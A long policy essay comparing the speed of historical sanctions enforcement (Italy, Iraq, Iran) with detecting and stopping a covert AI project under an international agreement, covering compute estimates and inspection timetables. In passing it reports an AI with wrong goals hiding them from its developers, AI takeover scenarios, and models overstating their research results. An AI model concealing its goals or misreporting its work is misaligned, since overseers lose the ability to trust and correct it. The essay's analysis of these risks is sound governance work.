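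Italy behaved much as Frey would have predicted. It had begun stockpiling coal in early 1934. It bought about 800,000 tons more oil in 1935 than in 1934 and stored some 300,000 tons of it, roughly one month's consumption. An embargo that caught Italy with its stocks of late 1934 would have taken full effect in about two months instead of three or more. A June 1936 newspaper report, archived on Papers Past, said Italy had "rushed in heavy supplies" when it saw where League policy was heading, so that its foreign trade in November was far above normal.

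Oil prices support the same conclusion. The Italian wholesale price index for oil products, which Ristuccia reproduces, had stayed between 80 and 85 for a year. It then rose from 85.1 in June 1935 to 102.8 in September and 120.3 in November, an increase of 41 per cent in five months. Ristuccia takes this as a sign that the market expected an embargo. That expectation probably explains part of the rise, especially before October. But the army was also buying more fuel, and in October the government raised taxes on oil and took control of imports. It then kept prices high to discourage consumption, which made the stocks last longer.

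Stockpiling cost Italy gold. Some of the 1,249 million lire that left the reserves in the last quarter of 1935 must have paid for supplies bought early. By prompting these purchases, the threat of an embargo helped the League's financial sanctions but weakened the embargo itself. Exchanging gold for supplies made sense for a government that expected to win within months. According to Papers Past's *War Supplies*, a report from the start of the war, Italy could probably finance the campaign for several months from its reserves and then by inflation, but only if it could still obtain supplies.

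Modern statistical work suggests that sanctions have some small effects very quickly. *Sanctions and the Exchange Rate in Time* (Eichengreen, Ferrari Minesso and colleagues, 2023) uses weekly data on 128 cases of sanctions between 1914 and 1945. When other countries restricted a target's exports, its currency lost about half a per cent of its value after one month. When they restricted its imports, its currency gained about 1.5 per cent, because the country had less to spend foreign money on. Embargoes on both exports and imports had no significant effect, as one would expect if the two effects offset each other.

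Freezing a target's foreign assets lowered its currency by almost 2 per cent at most, for up to three weeks. This estimate is the least certain of the three. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the rouble lost more than 60 per cent of its value against the dollar, but it recovered completely by the end of March. Eichengreen and colleagues warn against judging sanctions by the exchange rate, which can rise because a country can no longer buy what it wants. Their results cover only the first few weeks in the currency markets, so they do not show how long a government will hold out.

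Sudden sanctions also have drawbacks, since they give the target no chance to back down first and may require dozens of governments to prepare in secret. But even without American help, the League could have banned everything its members controlled on the first day. Waiting made sense only if Italy lost more each month from the existing sanctions than it gained by preparing for the next ones. Italy gained from the wait for an oil embargo, as a buyer of AI chips would gain from months of warning before an export ban.

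According to the CIA review, German and Japanese leaders were alarmed that the sanctions had nearly worked. Germany studied how Italy had resisted them, Japan sent a secret mission to do the same, and both looked for sources of raw materials and finance that an embargo could not reach.

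## Cases in which outside enforcement acted faster

Outside enforcement has sometimes been faster than it was in Manchuria and Ethiopia. In 1921 and 1925 the League of Nations helped end two invasions in about two weeks or less without applying any sanctions. Its successor, the United Nations, banned trade with Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. In 2025 UN sanctions on Iran returned through a procedure that Russia and China could not veto.

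| Case | Day 0 | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia in Albania | 2 Nov 1921: League learns of a new offensive | Day 5: Britain raises Article 16 | Day 15: Britain drops the request after Yugoslavia promises to withdraw |
| Greece in Bulgaria | 19 Oct 1925: border incident | Day 7: Council calls for a ceasefire | Day 11: Greece reports that its troops have left |
| Iraq in Kuwait | 2 Aug 1990: invasion | Day 4: UN bans trade with Iraq | Day 210: war ends with Iraq driven out |
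| Sanctions on Iran | 28 Aug 2025: three governments give notice | Day 22: Council fails to extend sanctions relief | Day 30: sanctions return |

The count for Iran starts with a formal complaint, because Iran had already been exceeding the agreed limits for years.

### Threatening before the gain is complete

In the autumn of 1921, months after Albania had appealed to the League, Yugoslav troops were advancing into the north of the country. On 2 November the League's secretary-general learned of a new offensive that threatened all of Albania. On 7 November the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, asked the Council to meet at once and decide whether to impose sanctions under Article 16. Yugoslav forces were still advancing that day, according to a minister's statement to the Commons (Hansard 1921).

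Allied ambassadors had just agreed on Albania's frontiers, so Yugoslavia had a definite line to withdraw behind. By the time the Council took up the case on 16 and 17 November, Yugoslavia had promised to withdraw. Britain dropped its request for action under Article 16, and the Council asked a three-member commission to report on the withdrawal.

The League of Nations Union (1921), a British group that campaigned for the League, offered two explanations in the same issue of its magazine. One article said Yugoslavia had yielded much more out of respect for public opinion than from fear of a blockade. The editorial credited the threat, and quoted a letter in which the Yugoslav prime minister, Nikola Pašić, protested at it but said his government would obey "in order to avoid the dangerous consequences of non-acceptance". His letter is better evidence than the magazine's guess about public opinion,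 though a leader in retreat may find it convenient to blame foreign pressure. The editorial also pointed out that Yugoslavia had a short coastline and that some of its neighbours were outside the League. A real blockade might therefore have let a lot of trade through, but Britain only needed to make Yugoslavia fear one.

On 19 October 1925 a border incident near Petrich, in south-western Bulgaria, led Greece to send troops to occupy the town. Bulgaria appealed to the League three days later, according to *October 19, 1925*, an account from the Bulgarian news agency BTA. Bulgarian soldiers had orders not to resist, and Time reported that the Greeks had advanced eight kilometres.

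The Council met in Paris on 26 October under Aristide Briand, who would also preside during the Manchurian crisis. Press Association's *League in Action* reported that he separated the urgent task of stopping the fighting and getting the troops home from the question of who was to blame, which would take time to answer. The Council therefore called for a withdrawal first and set up a commission of inquiry only as the Greeks were leaving.

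On 28 October, the Council still had no answer from Greece and discussed Article 16 in private. Press Association's *Evacuation of Bulgaria* reported that Britain, France, Italy and Spain had agreed to have their fleets ready for a blockade. Greece's acceptance arrived the same day, and on 30 October Greece announced that the evacuation was complete.

It is hard to tell how much the threat contributed. The Council was still discussing sanctions privately when the reply came, and the Greek minister in Paris had spoken of evacuation two days earlier. Seeing the great powers united against it may have been enough to make Greece withdraw.

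When a threat of sanctions works, enforcers don't have to spend time applying them and waiting for them to hurt. But conditions in 1921 and 1925 were unusually favourable, because neither invader had finished taking what it wanted and both were much weaker than the states opposing them. Bunk's *The Economic Weapon*, an online essay with the same title as Mulder's book, counts both cases as successes but argues that a powerful state such as Italy was a different case. Italy had reportedly been ready to help blockade Greece in 1925, but ten years later the threat of an oil embargo gave Mussolini another reason to hurry his conquest of Ethiopia.

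Briand saved time by separating the two questions, but that alone could not have made Greece leave. In October 1931, Japan refused a similar demand to withdraw.

### Rapid sanctions against Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The emir fled to Saudi Arabia, and the UN Security Council condemned the invasion the same day. Four days later, the Council banned trade with Iraq, except for medicine and humanitarian food, by thirteen votes to none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf Crisis*. On 25 August it authorised states to enforce the ban by military means. The League had started its main sanctions against Italy forty-six days after the invasion of Ethiopia, and it never used warships to enforce them.

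Even four days was too slow to prevent the conquest. Iraqi troops already held Kuwait, and Iraq annexed it on 8 August. The sanctions now had to force Iraq to leave.

On 5 December, 125 days after the invasion, the CIA director, William Webster, told the House Armed Services Committee (1990) that the embargo had stopped more than 90 per cent of Iraq's imports and exports. Iraq was losing about $1.5 billion a month in foreign earnings, and he expected it to have almost no usable foreign currency left by spring. The open-market price of a 50-kilogram bag of sugar had risen from $32 in August to $580 in November, at the official exchange rate.

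However, Webster said that sanctions were affecting the Iraqi military "only at the margins". The UN had cut the flow of supplies to almost nothing, but most of the army was sitting in defensive positions, so its equipment wore out slowly and its spare parts lasted longer. The government also cut civilian rations while raising those of soldiers and their families. Webster thought Iraq's forces could stay near their current readiness for as long as nine months if they did not have to fight.

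Many Americans wanted to give the embargo on Iraq more time. Two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, William Crowe and David Jones, said so in testimony to the Senate, reported by The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour on the eve of a UN vote on using force. Leading Democrats agreed. The economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues had studied 115 earlier embargoes and found none that had strangled an economy so effectively. They estimated that the embargo could eventually shrink Iraq's economy by as much as half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Embargo Debated* (1991). Embargoes that had achieved their political aims had cost the target, on average, only 2 to 3 per cent of its economy. George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, said the embargo would also weaken Iraq's air force within three to six months. If so, waiting might have made a later war easier.

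The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, replied that Saddam Hussein could "ride them out" because he controlled the country tightly and could put the army first. In the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Can't Rely on Iraq Sanctions, Cheney Says*, he also warned that waiting could break up the coalition. Webster wrote in January that hardship alone was unlikely to make Saddam retreat, and that Iraq's front-line infantry and artillery would probably not weaken much for six to twelve months. Even Hufbauer expected the embargo to erode over time, perhaps because Iran or China would resume trade with Iraq.

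Both sides accepted that sanctions were hurting Iraq but disagreed about whether the hardship would change Saddam's mind before the coalition lost patience. Hufbauer's comparison gave some reason to hope it would, but the earlier successes may have involved smaller demands than giving up an annexed country.

The United States and its allies began bombing on 17 January 1991, and the fighting stopped on 28 February with Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The embargo on Iraq had lasted 164 days before the bombing, about as long as the main sanctions against Italy had lasted when Addis Ababa fell. It was far tighter than those sanctions, but five and a half months was not enough in either case. The war made it impossible to know what a longer embargo would have done.

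### Deciding in advance and reversing the burden of the vote

The Security Council could move quickly over Kuwait because none of its five permanent members used a veto. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran through Resolution 2231. The agreement included a way to restore the sanctions even if some permanent members objected.

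The procedure for bringing the sanctions back became known as snapback. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, explains how it worked:

1. A party to the agreement notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. Within 30 days, the Council's president had to call a vote on continuing the sanctions relief.
3. If that resolution failed, the earlier sanctions returned automatically.

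Snapback saved time because governments had decided in 2015 which sanctions would return, so they did not have to negotiate a list during a crisis, as the Committee of Eighteen did in October 1935. It also changed what the Security Council had to vote on. New UN sanctions need at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so Russia or China can block them alone. Under snapback, the Council needed the same majority and no veto to continue the sanctions relief (RFE/RL, 2025), so Britain, France or the United States could bring the sanctions back alone.

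France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. They had offered to extend the arrangement if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), Iran did not take up the offer. On 10 September the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, announced an agreement with Iran to resume inspections, but the agreement set no deadlines for Iran.

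The vote took place on 19 September, day 22. Four members supported continued relief, nine opposed it and two abstained. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin on 26 September. The sanctions returned the following evening, New York time. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, among other things.

Russia and China called the procedure invalid. They argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use it by keeping some of their own sanctions on Iran and siding with the United States, which had left the agreement in 2018. They also accused the three governments of skipping the agreement's dispute procedure, which allowed 35 days to settle a disagreement, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Britain answered that the resolution required only a notification.

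The argument over those 35 days mattered because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. If the Europeans had opened a dispute on 28 August and then given 30 days' notice, the sanctions could not have returned before 1 November. By then the right to restore them would have lapsed.

Snapback could only speed up what happened after someone complained. By August 2025 Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit, and was running thousands of advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. The stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Iran, which says its programme is peaceful, had begun enriching to that level in 2021. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors had not been able to verify the stockpile since. Sanctions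 could make it harder for Iran to buy equipment but could not remove the uranium it already had.

The reversed vote also did not apply to later decisions. The Council needed to approve the members of an expert panel to monitor the restored sanctions, and it never did. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a proposal to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven members supported it, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports Russia's position that Resolution 2231 had expired and the Council had finished with the issue. The sanctions are still in force, but the Council has no panel of its own to report violations. France suggested studying other ways to enforce them. One possibility is a monitoring team of like-minded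 governments, like the one that replaced the UN's North Korea panel after a Russian veto in 2024.

### Setting inspection intervals by the violator's speed

Years of inspections had given the European governments detailed evidence about Iran's stockpile. The IAEA decides how often to check for secret violations by estimating how quickly a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb.

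The IAEA begins with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For uranium, the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. The significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) and 75 kilograms if it is less enriched.

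The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives a conversion time for each form of material, and a goal for how soon inspectors should detect its diversion:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
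| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Less enriched uranium takes the longest to convert for use in a weapon because the state must enrich it further. Irradiated fuel also takes time because the state must separate the useful material from highly radioactive waste. The IAEA has a limited number of inspectors, so it most often checks the material a violator could convert fastest. Inspectors of AI projects would need a similar estimate of how fast a violator could work.

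The conversion times deliberately assume that the violating state already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has built the other parts of the weapon. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. The IAEA may accept longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

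Even so, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for the most dangerous materials. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and a state needs 10 days to convert stolen plutonium metal. If it starts at a random moment, there is a one in three chance that inspectors visit during those 10 days. If it starts just after the inspectors leave, it can finish about 20 days before they return. For the other materials, the goal is about equal to the longest conversion time, so a violator could finish just as inspectors discover the theft. Governments would then have no time to decide on a response and make it work.

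Surprise inspections and equipment that sends data remotely can narrow this gap. The IAEA's 2022 glossary mentions both, and describes inspection plans based on each state's capabilities. But a timely inspection may still miss a diversion. When the IAEA planned checks of nuclear accounts in 2001, it defined a "high" probability of detection as 90 per cent and a "low" one as 20 per cent.

The most dangerous materials can leave little time for enforcement. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60 per cent enriched uranium, for example, contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. If the uranium is still in a pure compound, the IAEA's conversion time is one to three weeks, less than snapback's 30 days. Iran might need much longer in practice, because the IAEA's figure assumes working, tested facilities, and nobody has shown that Iran has them. The bombing also destroyed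 or badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants.

The IAEA's monthly goal depends on Iran letting inspectors in. By 13 November 2026, seventeen months after the first strikes, Iran had not let them return to any of the bombed sites. The agency had also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

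## How soon a prohibited AI project could reach a decisive capability

The IAEA can estimate how long it takes to turn plutonium into bomb parts because the steps are well known. No comparable figures exist for AI, since no project has yet reached a capability that others could no longer stop or undo. Forecasts for a project that breaks an agreement run from about a year to well over a decade, depending mainly on how much computing power the project has and how advanced its AI is when it starts.

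### What would make a capability decisive

A prohibited frontier AI project may be open or covert (hidden from the states or inspectors enforcing the agreement). Either kind succeeds if it reaches a decisive capability, meaning AI strong enough to give its holder an advantage that others can no longer stop or undo.

Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The paper says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and could greatly change the balance of economic and military power. But AGI would be decisive only if its holder were far enough ahead to use its lead before rival states caught up.

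A military advantage would probably take the longest to build, because better weapon designs still need factories. In a long online discussion of *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, one participant argued that outsiders would notice a secret project using its AI to build robots, chip plants and drone armies. The participant thought this protection would be weaker in a world that already had many robots and data centres, because the hidden AI could take control of existing machines.

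A cyber advantage needs much less construction. An AI running in an ordinary data centre could disable rivals' networks or steal their research if it was far better at breaking into computers than they were at defending them. But the victims could repair their software or disconnect their systems, so the advantage might be temporary unless the attacker quickly used it to achieve something permanent.

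The third possibility is a lead in AI research itself. If AI can do the research that produces better AI, a project a few months ahead can use its better AI to extend its lead. Forecasters call a very fast version of this process an intelligence explosion, or takeoff. The fear in the scenario is that it would end with a few people controlling "the world's only army of superintelligences for some months" (a superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human).

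Outsiders could date the fall of Addis Ababa to the day, but they might not be able to date an AI project's decisive advance, because the building and its power supply would look the same before and after it. The people running the project would also have good reason to keep the advance secret until they had used it.

Even the project's own staff might not notice when it reached a decisive capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that its goals were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. The state that broke the agreement could then lose control of the AI it had built, which Kokotajlo thinks is more likely than not under current conditions. A government that shared this view would have little reason to cheat, but one that trusted its own engineers might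 still try. Enforcers would therefore need to tie their deadline to an event they could observe well before the capability existed, such as the start of a large training run.

### What governs a project's speed

Compute means the chips used to train and run AI, and the calculations they perform. Forecasters often count it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). By 2025, the largest systems had more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much electricity as a medium-sized city.

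According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips, and a single frontier model might need millions by 2030. A project with fewer chips can do the same calculation more slowly. If a frontier model needs three million chips for three months, a hidden project with 500,000 of them would need eighteen months for one attempt, even if it kept them all running efficiently. It would also have fewer chips left for the experiments needed to decide which attempts are worth making.

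A project can save much of this effort by reading published research or hiring people who have worked elsewhere. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, or steal the stronger model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for tougher policies on Chinese AI, and its finding does not show how far Chinese developers would have got without copying. Kokotajlo similarly thinks that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China.

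A state could help a hidden project obtain both chips and knowledge. The Romanian news article *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) cites a report that China's spy agency has been secretly helping Chinese companies obtain advanced chips and information about AI.

Stolen knowledge is most useful to a project that is behind. Once the project passes everyone else, it has nobody left to copy and must do its own research. AI can now do part of that work, but running thousands of AI researchers also takes chips, so a shortage of compute limits the project's research labour too.

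### How much compute a state could hide

In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They track down existing chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones and put almost all of them in data centres that each side can inspect. The scenario is a recommendation, but its authors tried to predict how a country might cheat.

The AI Futures Project considered a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, to divert chips. It estimated that if the United States carried out its side of the plan well, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery.

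One branch of the scenario follows a smaller covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.25 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of which are used for AI research and development. The median estimate would give the project about 0.75 per cent of the world's total.

Past smuggling suggests that a hidden stock of this size is realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimated with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 was roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock and about as much as the American company xAI had at the time.

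That is a larger share than the AI Futures Project thinks China could hide, but the two estimates measure different things. The smuggled chips went to China as a whole, and nobody had to gather them in one secret project or hide them from inspectors inside the country. The smuggling also took place without the controls on chip factories that the 2029 agreement would include. But Epoch AI's figures are a reason to take the upper end of the 0.1 to 1.4 per cent range seriously, especially if governments carried out the plan less competently than the scenario assumes.

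A government negotiating an AI agreement could use the time to stockpile chips, as Italy did with oil in 1935, and longer public negotiations would make the hidden stock larger. But chips wear out. One participant in the scenario's discussion thought most would fail after about five years of use, so a covert project that could not replace them would slowly lose its compute.

### Why the forecasters expect a hidden project to be slow

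In the scenario, the covert project needs more than ten years to do what would otherwise be about one year of work. When a reader asked why, the forecasters answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project has far less of it. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, gives their best guess in *Plan A*, a list of open research questions: a project with a tenth of the research compute would take six times as long to go through an intelligence explosion, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

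If the same ratio holds for larger differences, a project with 1/*n* of the compute takes about *n*^0.78 times as long. The table applies this to the hidden stocks in the scenario. It assumes that a leading project would use 20 million H100-equivalents for research, a fifth of the scenario's research total, and would finish in one year.

| Hidden compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of world stock | Central estimate | 80 per cent interval for the slowdown |
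|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 36 years | 12–64 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 18 years | 7–28 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 7½ years | 4–10 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 4½ years | 3–6 years |

These figures are rough, since the group's own model is more detailed. They also depend on which project is treated as the leading one. If the leading project had all 100 million of the H100-equivalents used for research, the figure in the last row would be about 16 years. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by a blogger who helped write parts of the scenario, gives the group's own result as "somewhere north of a decade" for a project with about 1.5 per cent of the world's compute.

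A fourteenfold range in hidden compute thus changes the central estimate by about thirty years. The slowdown factor is also uncertain. Larsen says this is mostly because the forecasters do not know the current rate of software progress precisely, and adds that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects.

### Whether leaked algorithms would remove the delay

The main objection to expecting slow progress is that the scenario's agreement requires companies to publish their AI research, so a covert project could read almost everything the lawful projects discover. By the table's rule, an algorithm that made every chip ten times as productive would have the same effect as ten times as many chips. It would cut the time for a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents from 18 years to about three.

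The forecasters answer that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. In their plan, lawful projects therefore improve mainly by using more chips, while regulators hold back research into better algorithms. A discovery that works only on a huge cluster is of little use to a project with half a million chips, and Larsen would like to find ways to encourage such discoveries.

Several participants in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario were not convinced. One thought researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted the law to limit the sharing of such algorithms. Another replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A third doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, because officials would have to judge many small, ambiguous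 improvements by companies in different countries. This participant had more confidence that governments could control chips and factories, because they can count them.

Romeo Dean, another co-author, has conceded part of this. A participant quoted him as saying in a podcast interview that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, because openness alone would not discourage enough research.

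A hidden stock of chips also looks small only by the standards of current methods. One reader pointed out that if a human brain does one thousand trillion calculations a second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents can do at least 1.5 million times as many. The figure for the brain is a rough estimate, and nobody knows how to get as much out of each calculation as the brain does. But the comparison suggests that no physical limit prevents a hidden project of this size from becoming very capable. The forecast of more than a decade depends on nobody finding and spreading a much better method during that time.

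### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In October, Perrigo (2026) reported in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. The evidence on their progress is mixed.

METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. This is the strongest evidence of acceleration because METR had access to the company's internal data. Outsiders cannot check much of it, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

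Google DeepMind reported something different a month earlier. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability was still rising at a steady rate. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. Either the situation changed quickly or people at the company use the term for help that doesn't show up clearly in the internal measure.

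In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent, on their own, a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. It gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already seen the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

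These findings can all be true. METR measured how fast a whole company was improving, with people choosing the research questions and AI doing much of the work, whereas Epoch AI left the models to find the idea themselves. AI can double the pace of a well-run laboratory and still be a poor replacement for its best researchers. A covert project would therefore need experienced people, which would make it harder to keep secret, although it would need fewer of them as AI took over more of the work.

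Kokotajlo's median forecast in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and the scenario forecasts superintelligence by about 2030 if there is no agreement. The Epoch AI result is a reason to doubt such early dates, but weak evidence about the models that companies will build over the next two years.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical about what would follow. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which fits the difference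 between METR's findings and Epoch AI's.

If they are right, a state could have the most capable AI in the world for years before it gained a decisive advantage. Its army would first have to buy new equipment, retrain its officers and learn to trust the system. That would give enforcers more time to respond to a military threat. The delay would help them less against cyberattacks, which a small team could launch without reforming the army, and least against a lead in AI research, where only the laboratory would have to change. Their argument is about society in general, and a government that had secretly broken an agreement would be in more of a hurry than most organisations.

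### A hidden project far behind the frontier

How long a violator needs depends heavily on where it starts. A hidden project far behind the frontier has to catch up first and then go further than anyone else. Copying can make catching up much quicker, but the project still needs enough chips to go further. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Most other countries have far less than China, so a secret effort by one of them would probably take longer than the decade or more that the AI Futures Project expects.

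Enforcers would have the most time to act at the start of an agreement. Astral Codex Ten warns that as chips and algorithms improve, AI that needs a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only a university's hardware, and anyone could then hide the necessary machines. Enforcers would therefore have to keep revising their estimate of how long they have.

An open research policy also shortens the time a hidden project needs to catch up. In the scenario, companies in many countries reach the permitted level, and a hidden project in any of them could start from that level.

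### A hidden project near the frontier

The AI Futures Project's forecast of more than ten years is for a project that already knows most of what the leaders know and is held back mainly by a shortage of chips. With more chips, the delay would shrink quickly. Larsen estimates that a project with a tenth of a leading project's compute would take six years to do one year of the leading project's work. If the same rule holds at higher levels of compute, a project with half as much as the leader would take about twenty months.

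A state could hardly hide ten million chips, but it might not have to, because a company could keep its chips in a declared data centre and secretly use some of them for prohibited research. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were being used for, which is harder than finding them.

The project would move even faster if it stole the weights of a model that could already do AI research, because it would save the time and compute needed to train one. In the scenario, the lawful projects stop scaling up until they are confident they can prevent such theft, and they resume in January 2030. Larsen says they could stay paused longer if they were not confident, but that the plan depends to some extent on everyone eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible.

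The later an agreement begins, the less work a hidden project has left to do. According to the scenario, covert projects are much more worrying if governments wait until an intelligence explosion is well under way.

Whether a hidden project takes the lead also depends on how fast lawful projects advance. If they keep improving, a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips may never overtake them, but under a complete halt it would take the lead as soon as it improved at all. One of the forecasters imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips in a world that had dismantled its chip factories. By 2040 it might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from fully automating AI research. The participant who had proposed the halt replied that spies would probably find the project first, and that turning its AI into power would be harder in a world without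 advanced chips and robots. The forecaster thought the comparison could go either way.

### An open withdrawal by a leading state

A leading state could also leave the agreement and restart its own projects. Like Italy in October 1935, it would act openly and would already have the supplies it needed. For an AI project, these would be its best researchers, its most advanced models and every data centre on its territory.

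It could also have far more compute than when the agreement began. Kokotajlo warns that countries returning to the race after a deal collapsed might have ten or even a hundred times as much as they would have had without the deal. If Larsen's ratio worked in reverse, a year's work before the agreement would take two months with ten times the compute and about ten days with a hundred times. Ten days is probably too short, because some experiments and training runs take a minimum time however many chips are available. But even several months would be less time than the League had against Italy.

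For this reason the scenario proposes that countries destroy the data centres built after the deal if it breaks down. That would return the race to roughly its earlier speed, which in the scenario still leaves only about a year before superintelligence. The withdrawing state would also have to let someone destroy its most valuable machines just when it most wanted to use them.

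## How a prohibited AI project could be found and stopped, and how long each step takes

When a state openly leaves an AI agreement, other governments notice at once and can start deciding what to do. If the state stays in and cheats in secret, other governments first have to find the prohibited project.

One of the most detailed plans for enforcing an agreement is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban large training runs and some AI research, and open almost all AI data centres to inspectors.

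MIRI's detection methods deal only with covert violations, so an inspection timetable is little help against a government that withdraws from the agreement and expels the inspectors. The coalition would rely on nonproliferation and enforcement against open violations. Nonproliferation mostly means keeping chips and chip-making equipment away from states outside the agreement. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could end in military action.

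### Counting the chips

MIRI's draft limits training runs by their total number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Members would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility.

Governments would look for undeclared clusters by checking sales records, satellite images and electricity data, and by interviewing people who build data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. This is practical because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

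Finding existing chips would take longer. The table compares MIRI's timetable with the time each cluster would need to reach the prohibited limit.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

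For most cluster sizes, the target time for detection is about equal to the time a violator would need to reach the limit, so governments could find a cluster just as it passed the limit. The IAEA's detection goals have the same weakness. The largest clusters could pass the limit several times over on the first day.

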